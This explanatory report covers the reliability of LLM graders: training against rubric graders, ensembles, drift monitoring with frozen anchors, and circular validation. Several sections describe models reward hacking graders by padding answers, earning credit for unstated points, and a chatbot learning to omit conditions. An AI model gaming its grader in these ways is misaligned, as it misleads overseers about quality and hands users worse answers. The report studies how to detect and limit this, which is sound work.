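The overall correlation was misleading because most of the variation in scores was between prompts. Some prompts led to poor replies from every model, and the grader gave those replies low scores, but that doesn't help with choosing among replies to the same prompt. The correlation within prompts was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two replies to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time.

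Asking the grader to compare two replies directly removed most of the ties and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs. Some of these pairs included a deliberately bad reply, which made the task easier. Direct comparison helped less consistently in stricter tests with four replies. Landesberg took the dataset's reference scores as given, so the results show how well GPT-5 matched those scores, which may differ from people's views.

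The shop's anchor set has the same weakness, because it contains only one reply per question. Before using the grader to choose among replies, the staff should take a sample of questions, label several replies to each, and measure recovery on those replies.

### Training a model on the grader's scores

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes several responses to each prompt and the grader scores them. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely. Over hundreds of steps, behaviour that was very rare at first can become common.

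Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each response against a rubric. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to a separate set of health questions. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, Claude's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

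Yang and colleagues argue that Claude being a stricter grader can't explain this. A constant difference in strictness would separate the two curves but wouldn't make one fall while the other rises. But Claude's errors might have changed as the model's responses changed, so the comparison is strong evidence of exploitation but not proof.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied how the training grader's accuracy affects the outcome. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, and used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as an independent measure. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training grader newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

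| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits rejected by panel, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| New credits rejected by panel, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28% |

By the end of training, about two-thirds of the new credits GPT-4o-mini gave to medical responses were wrong by the panel's standard, even though its 83% agreement on those responses would look respectable on an anchor set. That share would rise somewhat even without growing exploitation, because real improvements become scarcer as training goes on. But quality did fall, as measured by HealthBench, a separate benchmark of health questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas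 with GPT-OSS-120B it was still rising at the end.

Both graders treated unstated points as stated, gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, and accepted responses that were on the right topic but didn't make the required point. GPT-4o-mini made these mistakes about seven times as often as the other grader. Using a more accurate grader therefore reduced the problem considerably but didn't remove it.

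A more accurate grader also can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Even after training with the stronger grader, model judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those that judged overall quality without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's responses covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The shop's grader has the same limitation because it checks only support. *RubricArmor* proposes repairing faults in the rubric before training, which would address this kind of failure more directly than a better grader.

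### Stopping early and other limits

The simplest way to limit optimisation is to stop before quality falls. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans, with a fixed copy of the original model as the grader. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 score plans during training. The two graders' scores began to diverge at about step 120, so the researchers kept the model from step 100.

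Early stopping depends on a second measure, because the training grader's score doesn't show when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, that score was highest at or near the end. They also found a signal that needs no second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. In every run, this probability peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The method worked in two subject areas with one model. Because it tracks progress towards the rubric, it couldn't reveal a fault in the rubric.

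Another common limit is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In tests with a smaller model, Goel and colleagues found that the penalty also blocked real progress, at least when Claude graded the plans. Plans met 23.3% of the rubric items with the penalty and 29.7% without it. A length limit worked better. Early runs had produced much longer plans, since a longer plan is likely to touch on more rubric items, so they penalised any plan over 750 words.

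Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so no single criterion earns a reward every time. It raised the average score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model late in training from 28.2% to as much as 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions.

Even with dropout, the science score fell by at least 16 points from its peak. The ordinary run had reached 67.5% near step 200, so stopping there would have worked better than training to the end with dropout. That peak is the best of many checkpoints, so it probably includes some luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a ten-point difference. Dropout is most useful when developers can't run a second grader often enough to find the peak.

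Limits on prompt edits are harder to interpret than a KL penalty because, as Wahi points out, a cap on the number or length of edits restricts the prompt's text rather than the system's behaviour. One short instruction can change most of a system's outputs, so developers still have to compare the outputs before and after an edit.

### Using more than one grader

A second grader can reveal exploitation only if it doesn't share the first one's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM graders with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. On criteria with graded scales, the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Sending uncertain cases from a decision model to an LLM grader improved on the best single grader by at most 2.7 points, even with cut-offs chosen using the correct answers.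 Stronger models from the same companies repeated many of the same errors.

A second grader also stops being independent once developers use its score to choose among many checkpoints or prompts. They are then optimising against it too, though less intensively than against the training grader.

Developers can instead put several graders in the loop and optimise their average score. An output then has to mislead most of them to do well. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much shared errors weaken this defence. If each of J graders has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two graders' errors is ρ, then

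variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Four graders cut the variance to a quarter if their errors are independent. But in Afrin and Shihab's measurements, four graders were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true equivalents may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another model's scores, and any noise in those scores looks exactly like an error that all the graders share.

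Disagreement among the graders can't reveal a shared error. If every grader gives a reply 8 out of 10, the reply may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all the graders may have overrated it. The scores are identical either way, so you need evidence from outside the group to tell the two cases apart.

Afrin and Shihab used five scoring models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Averaging the five scores clearly reduced how much the winning answer's score overstated its quality, compared with using a single model. But the share of problems where the chosen answer was correct rose by only 2.8 percentage points, to 10.0%. A perfect selector would have reached about 37%. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

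Requiring every grader to approve can also weaken the feedback. Elganayni and colleagues tuned one model's prompt on the lowest score from three graders. The score on that measure rose by 0.79 points. When the lenient and strict graders scored separately, the lenient grader's score rose by 0.99 and the strict grader's fell by 0.78. They suggest that the graders' criticisms conflicted, so the search had no consistent direction to follow.

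### Labelling the optimised outputs

New human labels on the system's current outputs are the most direct check, because they cover the answers that optimisation has made common. Such checks have shown that training on a grader's scores can produce improvements that people recognise. Goel and colleagues had 25 machine-learning experts compare plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of comparisons and gave them an average of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original's.

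However, the same experts judged the trained model's plans more feasible in only 36.4% of comparisons and clearer to carry out in 43.7%. During training, the grader's scores for cost and effort had improved while Claude's had worsened, and the experts' judgement of feasibility is consistent with Claude's scores. But a second grader isn't a full substitute for people here. A jury of three leading models compared the plans under the experts' guidelines and had a kappa of only 0.297 with the experts. The experts also never compared the model from step 100 with a later one, so their preference doesn't show that stopping early was necessary.

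In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), people checked the grader rather than the trained model. Two of the researchers labelled 664 rubric items from 100 maths solutions, taken at regular intervals throughout training. The grader agreed with them on 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76. This is more informative than a check before training, but ten solutions from each stage are too few to show reliably whether agreement fell over time.

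Their results also show why developers should check more than one sign of exploitation. When a single rubric score rewarded the whole solution, the average share of correct final answers across six benchmarks rose from 53% to 69%, and the share of solutions stuck in repetitive loops fell from 56.8% to 48.1%. But the average number of self-correcting phrases per solution also rose, from 0.9 to 25.4, which on its own looks like padding to please the grader. Rewarding individual steps instead raised accuracy to about 73% and cut looping further, to 26.5%.

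A fairly small sample can expose large-scale exploitation if the staff draw it from answers the grader has passed. Of the answers the shop's grader passed, 18 of 144 (12.5%) were unsupported before tuning and 70 of 178 (39%) after it. In a random sample of 50 passed answers, the staff would expect to find about six unsupported ones before tuning and about 20 after it. A rise from 12.5% to 18% would add only about three, which could easily be chance, so the staff would need several hundred labels to detect it.

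## How graders drift and how fixed anchors detect it

New labels show how well a grader works now, but not why its agreement has changed. Suppose the shop's staff label a new sample six months after launch and agree with the grader on 74% of answers, down from 84%. A change over time in how well a grader agrees with the human standard is called grader drift, and here it has three possible causes. The grader may have changed, because the provider updated the model or a colleague edited the prompt. The chatbot's answers may have changed and now include more cases that the grader gets wrong. Or the staff may have changed their minds about what counts as supported.

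The staff can look for each cause by rerunning the grader on old answers and relabelling those answers by hand. If the grader has changed, some verdicts will differ from the originals, and if the staff's criteria have changed, some labels will. If the verdicts and labels stay the same, the new answers are the likely cause.

### When the grading model changes

The most detailed evidence on switching grader models comes from *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit with hypotheses fixed before any data were collected. Twelve models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays. The audit measured each model's severity, its tendency to score below or above the human standard. On the Portuguese essays, which were marked out of 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6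 averaged 189 points below them.

These two models differ by 219 points, but correlations don't show the gap, since all twelve models' correlations with the human marks lay between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the average marks of two trained raters were only about 1% of the scale apart, while the models' averages covered 15% to 33% of it. Part of this difference arises because eleven raters naturally cover a wider range than two, but even on a measure that allows for this, the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'.

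The audit also compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays. A positive shift means the newer model gave higher marks.

| Change of model | Shift in average mark | Weighted kappa, older model | Weighted kappa, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
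| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they followed no predictable pattern. One Sonnet update raised marks and the next lowered them by three times as much. A school that switched to Sonnet 4.6 between terms would see its pupils' average fall by 133 points even if they wrote as well as before.

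Some shifts are improvements, as with Nova 2 Lite, whose marks were much closer to the human marks than its predecessor's. Agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs, although the researcher had expected only severity to drift.

These differences are between named versions, so they show how large a change can be, but not how often providers change a model without telling anyone. The audit also accessed every model through one hosting platform, so some of each shift may come from the platform's software. The platform withdrew Sonnet 4 from the researcher's account partway through the study.

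A small fixed set of essays is enough to detect most of these shifts. In a later, exploratory part of the audit, the older and newer models both marked the same 20 essays. A paired t-test for a nonzero average difference detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Pairing helps because it removes the noise from differences in essay quality, leaving only differences in how the two models mark the same essay. Those differences had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, so the average over 20 essays had a standard error of about 11 to 23 points. That is small compared with a shift of 133 points but not with the Opus shift of 19, which took about 100 essays to detect.

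Rerunning a grader on old answers can reveal that it has changed without using any human labels, but human labels are needed to tell whether the change improved it.

Editing the prompt can have a similar effect to changing the model. When the researcher reworded the Portuguese rubric, the models kept nearly the same order from lenient to severe, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Rewording the English rubric changed the order much more, with a correlation of 0.56. So the shop should re-score its anchors after any edit to the grader prompt, however minor it looks.

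### Stronger models aren't always better graders

A stronger model may agree with people less well than the grader it replaces. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, a judgement that can't be checked against a right answer. It compared their choices with those of experienced researchers on 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60% agreement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

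With 92 pairs, though, these differences are weak evidence, and almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of guessing. A score of 60% means 55 correct pairs, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. Even Fable 5's result, and its lead over a model that scores 50%, could be luck.

The experts' own agreement also limits how high a model can score. Baig and colleagues estimate this agreement at 77%, counting only labels researchers felt confident about and pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. The results aren't reliable enough to rank the models, but they give no reason to assume that a model that is stronger at other tasks will also grade better.

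### Telling a changed grader from a changed product

Developers often watch a grader's scores on live outputs for signs that their product has got worse. Netflix uses LLM graders to check short explanations of why it recommends a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) treats a sustained fall in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the model writing them has got worse, but the share would also fall if the grader became stricter.

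*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a monitor that distinguishes changes in the chatbot from changes in the grader. It runs beside the ordinary monitor of live scores and regularly re-scores a fixed set of human-labelled anchor answers. A change to the chatbot can't affect these old answers or their labels, so if their scores move, the grader must have changed.

1. **Set a baseline.** Before monitoring starts, the grader scores every anchor. The program works out the gap between the grader's score and the human one, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and rescales it:

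   rescaled gap = (grader's score − human score + 1) / 2

   A value of 0.5 means that the two scores match. The baseline is the average over all the anchors.
2. **Re-score an anchor.** After every few live answers, the program picks one anchor at random, and the current grader scores it again.
3. **Place two bets.** The program keeps two stakes for each quality the grader scores, and each stake starts at 1. One grows if the grader has become harsher and the other if it has become more lenient. For the harsher direction, the program multiplies the stake by

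   1 + λ × (baseline − rescaled gap)

   and for the lenient direction it reverses the sign of the bracket. The bet size λ depends only on earlier checks, and a cap stops the stake from going below zero.
4. **Compare the stakes with a threshold.** The anchor monitor raises an alarm when any stake reaches 2R/α, where R is the number of qualities and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm.
5. **Decide what changed.** Suppose the monitor of live scores raises an alarm. The program waits for a further W answers, called the guard window. If the anchor monitor has raised an alarm by then, the verdict is that the grader changed. Otherwise the verdict is that the product changed. An alarm from the anchors alone also counts as a changed grader.

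The threshold works on the same principle as PACE's test for accepting prompt edits. While the grader stays the same, each bet leaves the stake unchanged on average, so the chance that the stake ever reaches N is at most 1/N, however long the monitor runs and however often people check it. Dividing α among the 2R stakes keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below α.

### A worked example

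In the shop, SUPPORTED counts as 1 and UNSUPPORTED as 0. The grader wrongly passes 18 of the 200 anchor answers and wrongly fails 14. The average gap is (18 − 14) / 200, or 0.02, so the baseline is 0.51. The grader scores only one quality, and the staff accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the threshold is 2 × 1 / 0.05, or 40.

Now an update makes the grader fail 20 more of the supported anchors. The average gap falls by 0.10, from 0.02 to −0.08. Because rescaling halves it, the rescaled gap falls by only 0.05, from 0.51 to 0.46. If every check showed exactly this shift and λ were 1, each check would multiply the stake for a harsher grader by 1.05. The number of checks needed is

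ln 40 / ln 1.05 ≈ 75.6

so the alarm comes at check 76. With one check after every five live answers, the shop would have graded 380 answers by then.

Real checks are noisier, because a single anchor can't show a gap of 0.05. Each check multiplies the stake by 1.51 if the grader wrongly fails the anchor, by 0.51 if it wrongly passes it, and by 1.01 if the verdict matches the label. After the update, the grader wrongly fails 34 of the 200 anchors, wrongly passes 18, and matches the label on 148. The stake then typically grows by about 1.7% per check, so an alarm takes about 220 checks, or 1,100 live answers. A shop that handles few questions should re-score all its anchors at once instead, particularly when it knows the date of an update.

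The calculation assumes that an unchanged grader always gives an anchor the same score, as it did in Li's experiments, which reused stored scores. If a grader's verdicts vary between runs, the baseline needs several scores per anchor. Otherwise a small error in the baseline could accumulate until it triggers a false alarm.

### How well the monitor works

Li tested the monitor on two sets of human-rated texts, one of chatbot replies and one of summaries. Each condition used 60 random simulated streams of 1,200 items, each with a change after item 300. In the main set-up, the program re-scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item.

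One test replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the chatbot replies, the monitor reported a changed grader in all 60 streams, typically about 500 items after the change. A separate comparison counts only 97% of these alarms as detections, so two of them probably came before the change. On the summaries, the monitor detected the change in 50 of 60 streams and raised no alarm in the rest. It never reported a change in the product, but that is expected, because the monitor of live scores reacts only to falling scores and a more lenient grader raises them.

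The harder test gave the original model a stricter prompt, which lowered the scores of live items too and so could set off both monitors. With a guard window of 300 items, the verdict was correct in 110 of the 120 streams of chatbot replies and wrongly attributed the drop in scores to the product in the other ten. The product had also got worse in half of the 120, and Li counts "the grader changed" as the right verdict there too. Shortening the guard window to 50 items raised wrong verdicts from ten to 29. On the summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores more, all 120 verdicts were correct with the longer window.

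If only the product changes, the chance that the monitor wrongly attributes the change to the grader is at most α. The chance of the opposite mistake, attributing a grader change to the product, has no fixed limit and depends on whether the anchors raise an alarm in time. In another test, with a larger artificial shift, Li used only 50 anchors and re-scored one after every 20 items. The live monitor raised its alarm long before the anchors did, and 48 of 60 streams with a changed grader got the wrong verdict.

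A longer guard window reduces such mistakes without extra labels, but it delays the response to a real fault in the product. With 100 customer questions a day, a window of 300 answers means customers get bad advice for three more days before staff know where to look.

Li also tried what the paper calls the usual industry practice, which is to run a z-test on the most recent anchor scores at the 5% level after every new score. When nothing had changed, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot-reply streams and 67% of the summary streams. The 5% error rate applies to a single test, and 27 independent tests would give a 75% chance of at least one false alarm. Li's monitor raised a false alarm in about 3% of the same streams. The Page–Hinkley test, a classical alternative, also kept false alarms low with its threshold set on streams known to be stable, but it detected the more lenient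 model in only 8% of the chatbot-reply streams.

These results are good, but they cover only one change of model and one change of prompt. The 60 streams are reshuffles of the same texts, so a score of 60 out of 60 doesn't mean the monitor would catch 60 different updates.

### What frozen anchors cannot see

The monitor tracks only the average gap, so it misses new errors that cancel out. Suppose an update makes the shop's grader wrongly pass ten more anchors and wrongly fail ten more. The average gap stays at 0.02, but agreement on the anchors falls from 84% to 74%. Similarly, when Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correctness score for chatbot replies moved by less than 0.01, but the old and new models gave the same score to only about 70% of the replies. The shop can catch these errors by also tracking sensitivity and specificity on the anchors.

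An alarm shows that the grader's scores have shifted, but not whether they have got better or worse. The human labels don't change, so they cancel out of the change in the average gap, leaving only the change in the grader's scores. An update that moved 20 verdicts in the same direction would set off the same alarm whether it corrected them or spoiled them.

A change limited to one topic is harder to detect because the other anchors dilute it. If an update makes the grader fail eight supported anchors about delivery fees but changes no other grades, the rescaled gap moves by only 0.02. Even without noise, an alarm would take 187 checks instead of 76. The shop could run a separate monitor for each topic, but each would need enough anchors of its own, and the thresholds would have to rise to keep false alarms rare.

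When the grader and the chatbot change together, the verdict is only that the grader changed. Li chose this rule because a changed grader makes the scores on live answers untrustworthy. Staff therefore can't take this verdict as evidence that the chatbot is fine. Before they can judge the chatbot again, they have to label some current answers themselves or correct the new grader's scores for its known errors.

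### When the items change

Frozen anchors can't show that the grader works badly on new kinds of answers, because they contain none. The optimised chatbot that learned to omit conditions is an extreme case. Agreement fell to 59% on its current answers but stayed at 84% on the anchors. Ordinary changes in customers' questions or the shop's policies can have the same effect without anyone optimising against the grader.

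Agreement can also change when the mix of supported and unsupported answers changes, even if the grader is as accurate as before on each kind. If agreement falls because specificity has dropped, the grader is failing on something new, and the staff need anchors for it and perhaps a rule.

A prompt tuned on past answers can lose more accuracy after such a change than an untuned one. Kleinkop and colleagues simulated this with streams of 500 turns from e-commerce conversations, in which the distribution of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. They re-tuned the grader prompt at six scheduled points in each stream, using several search methods. For one type of stream, the table shows how much tuning reduced the grader's mean absolute error compared with the original prompt. A negative number means that tuning increased the error.

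| Grader and tuning method | Just before the change | Just after it | After the next re-tuning | End of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, new rubrics (small search) | 54.3% | −8.4% | −3.9% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, new rubrics (medium search) | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GEPA, then examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4, new rubrics (large search) | 59.2% | −11.0% | 16.0% | 38.6% |
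| Gemma 4, examples only | 39.7% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% |

Three of these five tuned prompts did worse than the original right after the change, but all three were much better than it by the end. Rewritten rubrics declined the most. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect these rubrics had become too specialised to the earlier conversations, but didn't test this directly.

For GPT-5.4 nano, the reversal arose partly because the later conversations suited the original prompt better. The published figures imply that this prompt's error fell from roughly 0.83 to 0.62 at the change. But the tuned rubrics also got worse in absolute terms. With the small search, for example, the error rose from 0.38 to 0.67.

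Re-tuning sooner reduced error in a smaller trial, where a program re-tuned the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 turns reached 0.4. Compared with the fixed schedule, median error over the whole stream fell from 0.59 to 0.49 with GEPA and from 0.53 to 0.47 with the medium rubric search. But a window of only 20 scores will trigger some needless searches, and each one is another chance to fit noise.

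These figures are medians of only three streams, and the simulated graders received human scores for every turn immediately. The shop might label 50 answers a week, so it would notice a change much later and have fewer answers to learn from.

### Weekly checks with people

Netflix looks for changes in its items by having people label new ones every week. During its online tests, Kong and colleagues sampled about 300 explanations a week, including ones the grader had passed at once, passed after revision or rejected. They sampled more heavily from titles new to the catalogue, where they expected drift to appear first. At least three people labelled each explanation, and the majority label was the standard.

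The grader doesn't have to reach a fixed score. Instead, Kong and colleagues compare both the grader and each person with the majority label, and the program raises an alert when

grader's score < average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

The score can be specificity (the share of good explanations the grader passes) or how often the grader rejects a bad explanation for the same reason people do. The rule adjusts for difficulty because people disagree more in a week of hard cases, which increases the standard deviation and gives the grader more leeway.

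That leeway can become too generous, since a standard deviation calculated from a few raters is unreliable. Suppose three raters have specificities of 95%, 90% and 85%. The average is 90%, the standard deviation is 5 points, and the grader has to reach 80%. If the third rater has a careless week and scores 70%, the average falls to 85% but the standard deviation rises to 13 points. The grader can then drop to about 59% without an alert. A fixed minimum alongside the relative rule would prevent this.

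No alert occurred during the five-week main test, even on new titles. This is mild evidence that the grader was stable. But an alert is supposed to start a new round of tuning, so that part of the system was never tested in live use. Five weeks is also short compared with the yearly changes in taste and catalogue that the system has to handle.

People reading the samples found problems that the scores did not reflect. Whether some explanations were acceptable depended on how confidently they made their claim. Some compared stand-up comedy specials that shared surface labels but came from very different cultural settings. Other explanations met every required criterion and still read oddly. These explanations don't necessarily lower agreement, because raters who follow the same guidelines as the grader will pass them too. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines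 and re-tune the graders to match.

### When people's criteria change

The Netflix reviewers changed their standard because of what they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) calls this "criteria drift" and presents EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria and graders, asks the user to grade some outputs, and selects the graders that best match the user's grades. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also work out their criteria by grading. Some criteria depend on the outputs a person has seen, so nobody could have written them all down in advance.

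This happened at the shop when replies like the one about headphones led staff to change ten labels to UNSUPPORTED. If the grader had passed all ten, its agreement with the labels would have fallen from 178 of the 200 answers (89%) to 168 (84%), even though none of its verdicts had changed.

Li's monitor would not raise an alarm in this case, because neither the grader nor the frozen labels changed. Once the staff add the new rule to the grader prompt, the grader will give failing grades to more anchors, and the monitor could then raise an alarm that the grader has become harsher, even though the edit brought the grader closer to what the staff want.

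Criteria drift also limits how well prompt search can work. If the staff were still working out their standard as they labelled, early and late labels may follow different rules, and the search will favor prompts that fit both. The staff can check for this with little effort by relabelling some of the first answers at the end, without seeing their original labels. If many labels change, they should settle the guide and revise the older labels before tuning anything.

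Anchors therefore need to be updated occasionally, but replacing them all at once would prevent comparison with earlier scores. When the shop changes its labelling guide, the staff can relabel the old anchors under the new rules and rescore them with the current grader to set a new baseline. They should also keep the old labels so they can measure how much of any change in reported agreement came from the new rules. They can add new kinds of answers as a separate group with its own baseline, so that the average for the original anchors doesn't shift.

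Netflix adds each week's labelled sample to its tuning data, so a grader later tuned on that data needs to be checked against new labels.

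## Circularity: when models supply the standard they are judged by

Relabelling an anchor set after a rule change might take the shop's staff several days. A strong language model could do it in minutes, but the grader's agreement score would then measure how well one model agrees with another. Validation is circular when a model's verdicts are checked against a standard that models produced or shaped. This is most obvious when a model writes the labels, but it can also happen when people write them.

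### Labels written by a model

Suppose a model relabels the shop's anchors and gets 10% wrong, while the grader is still wrong on 16%. Their agreement rate depends on how many mistakes they share.

| Overlap between the mistakes | Measured agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Only as much as chance produces | 77% |
| The grader repeats every mistake in the labels | 94% |

The grader agrees with careful human labels 84% of the time in all three cases. Model-written labels can therefore make it look worse or better than it is. They are more likely to make it look better when the labelling model and the grader have similar weaknesses.

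Wahi admits that having a model label 39 of the 54 code directories puts the model in the position the paper argues against, but the results section still calls all 54 "expert-labeled". This matters for the finding that agreement improved when the grader wrote its reasons before its score. All five extra exact matches in that round could be among the 39 model-labelled directories, in which case the new order brought the grader closer to the labelling model but not to the engineers. Separate results for the two groups would help show whether this happened, though the 15 directories that engineers scored are too few for a precise answer.

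### The dispute over relevance labels

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have argued about this question at length. They compare systems using test collections, which contain queries, documents and human labels marking which documents are relevant to each query. Labelling is expensive, so many researchers now want LLMs to do it.

Supporters of LLM labels point to their agreement with human labels. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites work in which LLM labels correlated strongly with those of trained assessors and were generally better than crowdsourced ones. Replacing human labels with LLM labels also ranked search systems in a similar order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.8 or more. Tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.8 means that 90% of pairs keep their order. Among 20 systems, 19 of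 the 190 pairs would be reversed. This does little harm if the reversed pairs are nearly tied, but it could change which system comes first.

Another argument is that LLM assessors are often more self-consistent than people, as *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) notes. Consistency reduces random error, but a model can still make the same mistake every time.

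Opponents of LLM grading object to it in principle, as well as to its error rate. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) quotes Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz, who hold that "a true gold standard must originate from human assessments" because only people can say what is useful to them. It also quotes Ian Soboroff, who argues that relevance depends on "the entire cognitive state of the person", which changes during a search.

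Clarke and Dietz add that LLM labels may be "a strong ranking method, rather than a valid evaluation metric". If a model can tell which documents are relevant, a developer can use it to rank search results. Suppose the shop does this and then evaluates its search tool with labels from the same model. The tool will get a near-perfect score, and a better tool will lose points wherever it corrects one of the model's mistakes.

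*Judging the Judges* (2025) raises the same concern and describes an entry in a 2024 evaluation of search-based question answering. The entry scored consistently higher with fully automatic labels than with human ones. The higher score alone is weak evidence of circularity, because a lenient labeller would raise every entry's score. A rise in the entry's rank would be stronger evidence.

*LLMs as Assessors* describes a compromise in which the LLM judges the documents it is confident about and people judge the rest. This saves labour, but nobody sees the cases where the model is confident and wrong. To find such errors, people would also need to label a random sample of the confident cases.

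The supporters' results justify using LLM labels to separate clearly different systems, but give much weaker support for using them to choose between two close competitors, especially if one competitor relies on the labelling model.

### When graders agree with one another

Developers can also leave out human labels and treat agreement among several graders as a sign that the graders' judgments are correct. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a method that splits a rubric into criteria and finds those on which five graders disagree most. An editing model, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrites only those criteria, without seeing any human labels. For comparison, Han and Kim had the same model rewrite an equal number of other criteria. They fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation began.

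These are the results on SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts have scored.

| Rubric | Agreement among graders (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the graders by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a small improvement is still possible. On two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of chatbot dialogue, neither kind of agreement met the standard the researchers had set for improvement. The medical test had little chance of showing an effect, because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of its items.

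The shop's unclear rule about sealed headphones shows how graders can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. A model can rewrite the rule so that graders judge the chatbot's sentence either alone or together with the customer's message. Both versions will make the graders more consistent, but only one matches what the staff want. Disagreement among graders is a good way to find an unclear rule, but a person has to decide what the rule should be. In Han and Kim's study, the editing model also came from the same family as three of the five graders, so it may have favoured wordings that those three understood the same way.

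Graders from different companies can also make the same mistake. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim used a criterion under which a response fails if it asks the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a response that consisted only of such questions. Claude correctly wrote in its explanation that the response broke the rule, but still marked the criterion as met.

#### A test for shared errors

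Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared three kinds of agreement: between people, between graders, and between graders and people. If graders and people measure the same quality and their errors are independent, the third correlation should follow from the other two:

expected correlation = √(correlation between people × correlation between graders)

Five graders and three people scored 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages. The expected values below come from applying this formula to the published correlations.

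| Quality | Between people | Between graders | Graders and people, expected | Graders and people, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.50 | 0.418 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.36 | 0.239 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.36 | 0.207 |

On task quality, which has requirements that a grader can check, the graders' agreement with people came fairly close to the expected value. On the other two qualities, graders agreed with each other about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% of that level. Random error can't explain this gap, so the graders must share some tendency that people don't have, or fail to detect something that people notice.

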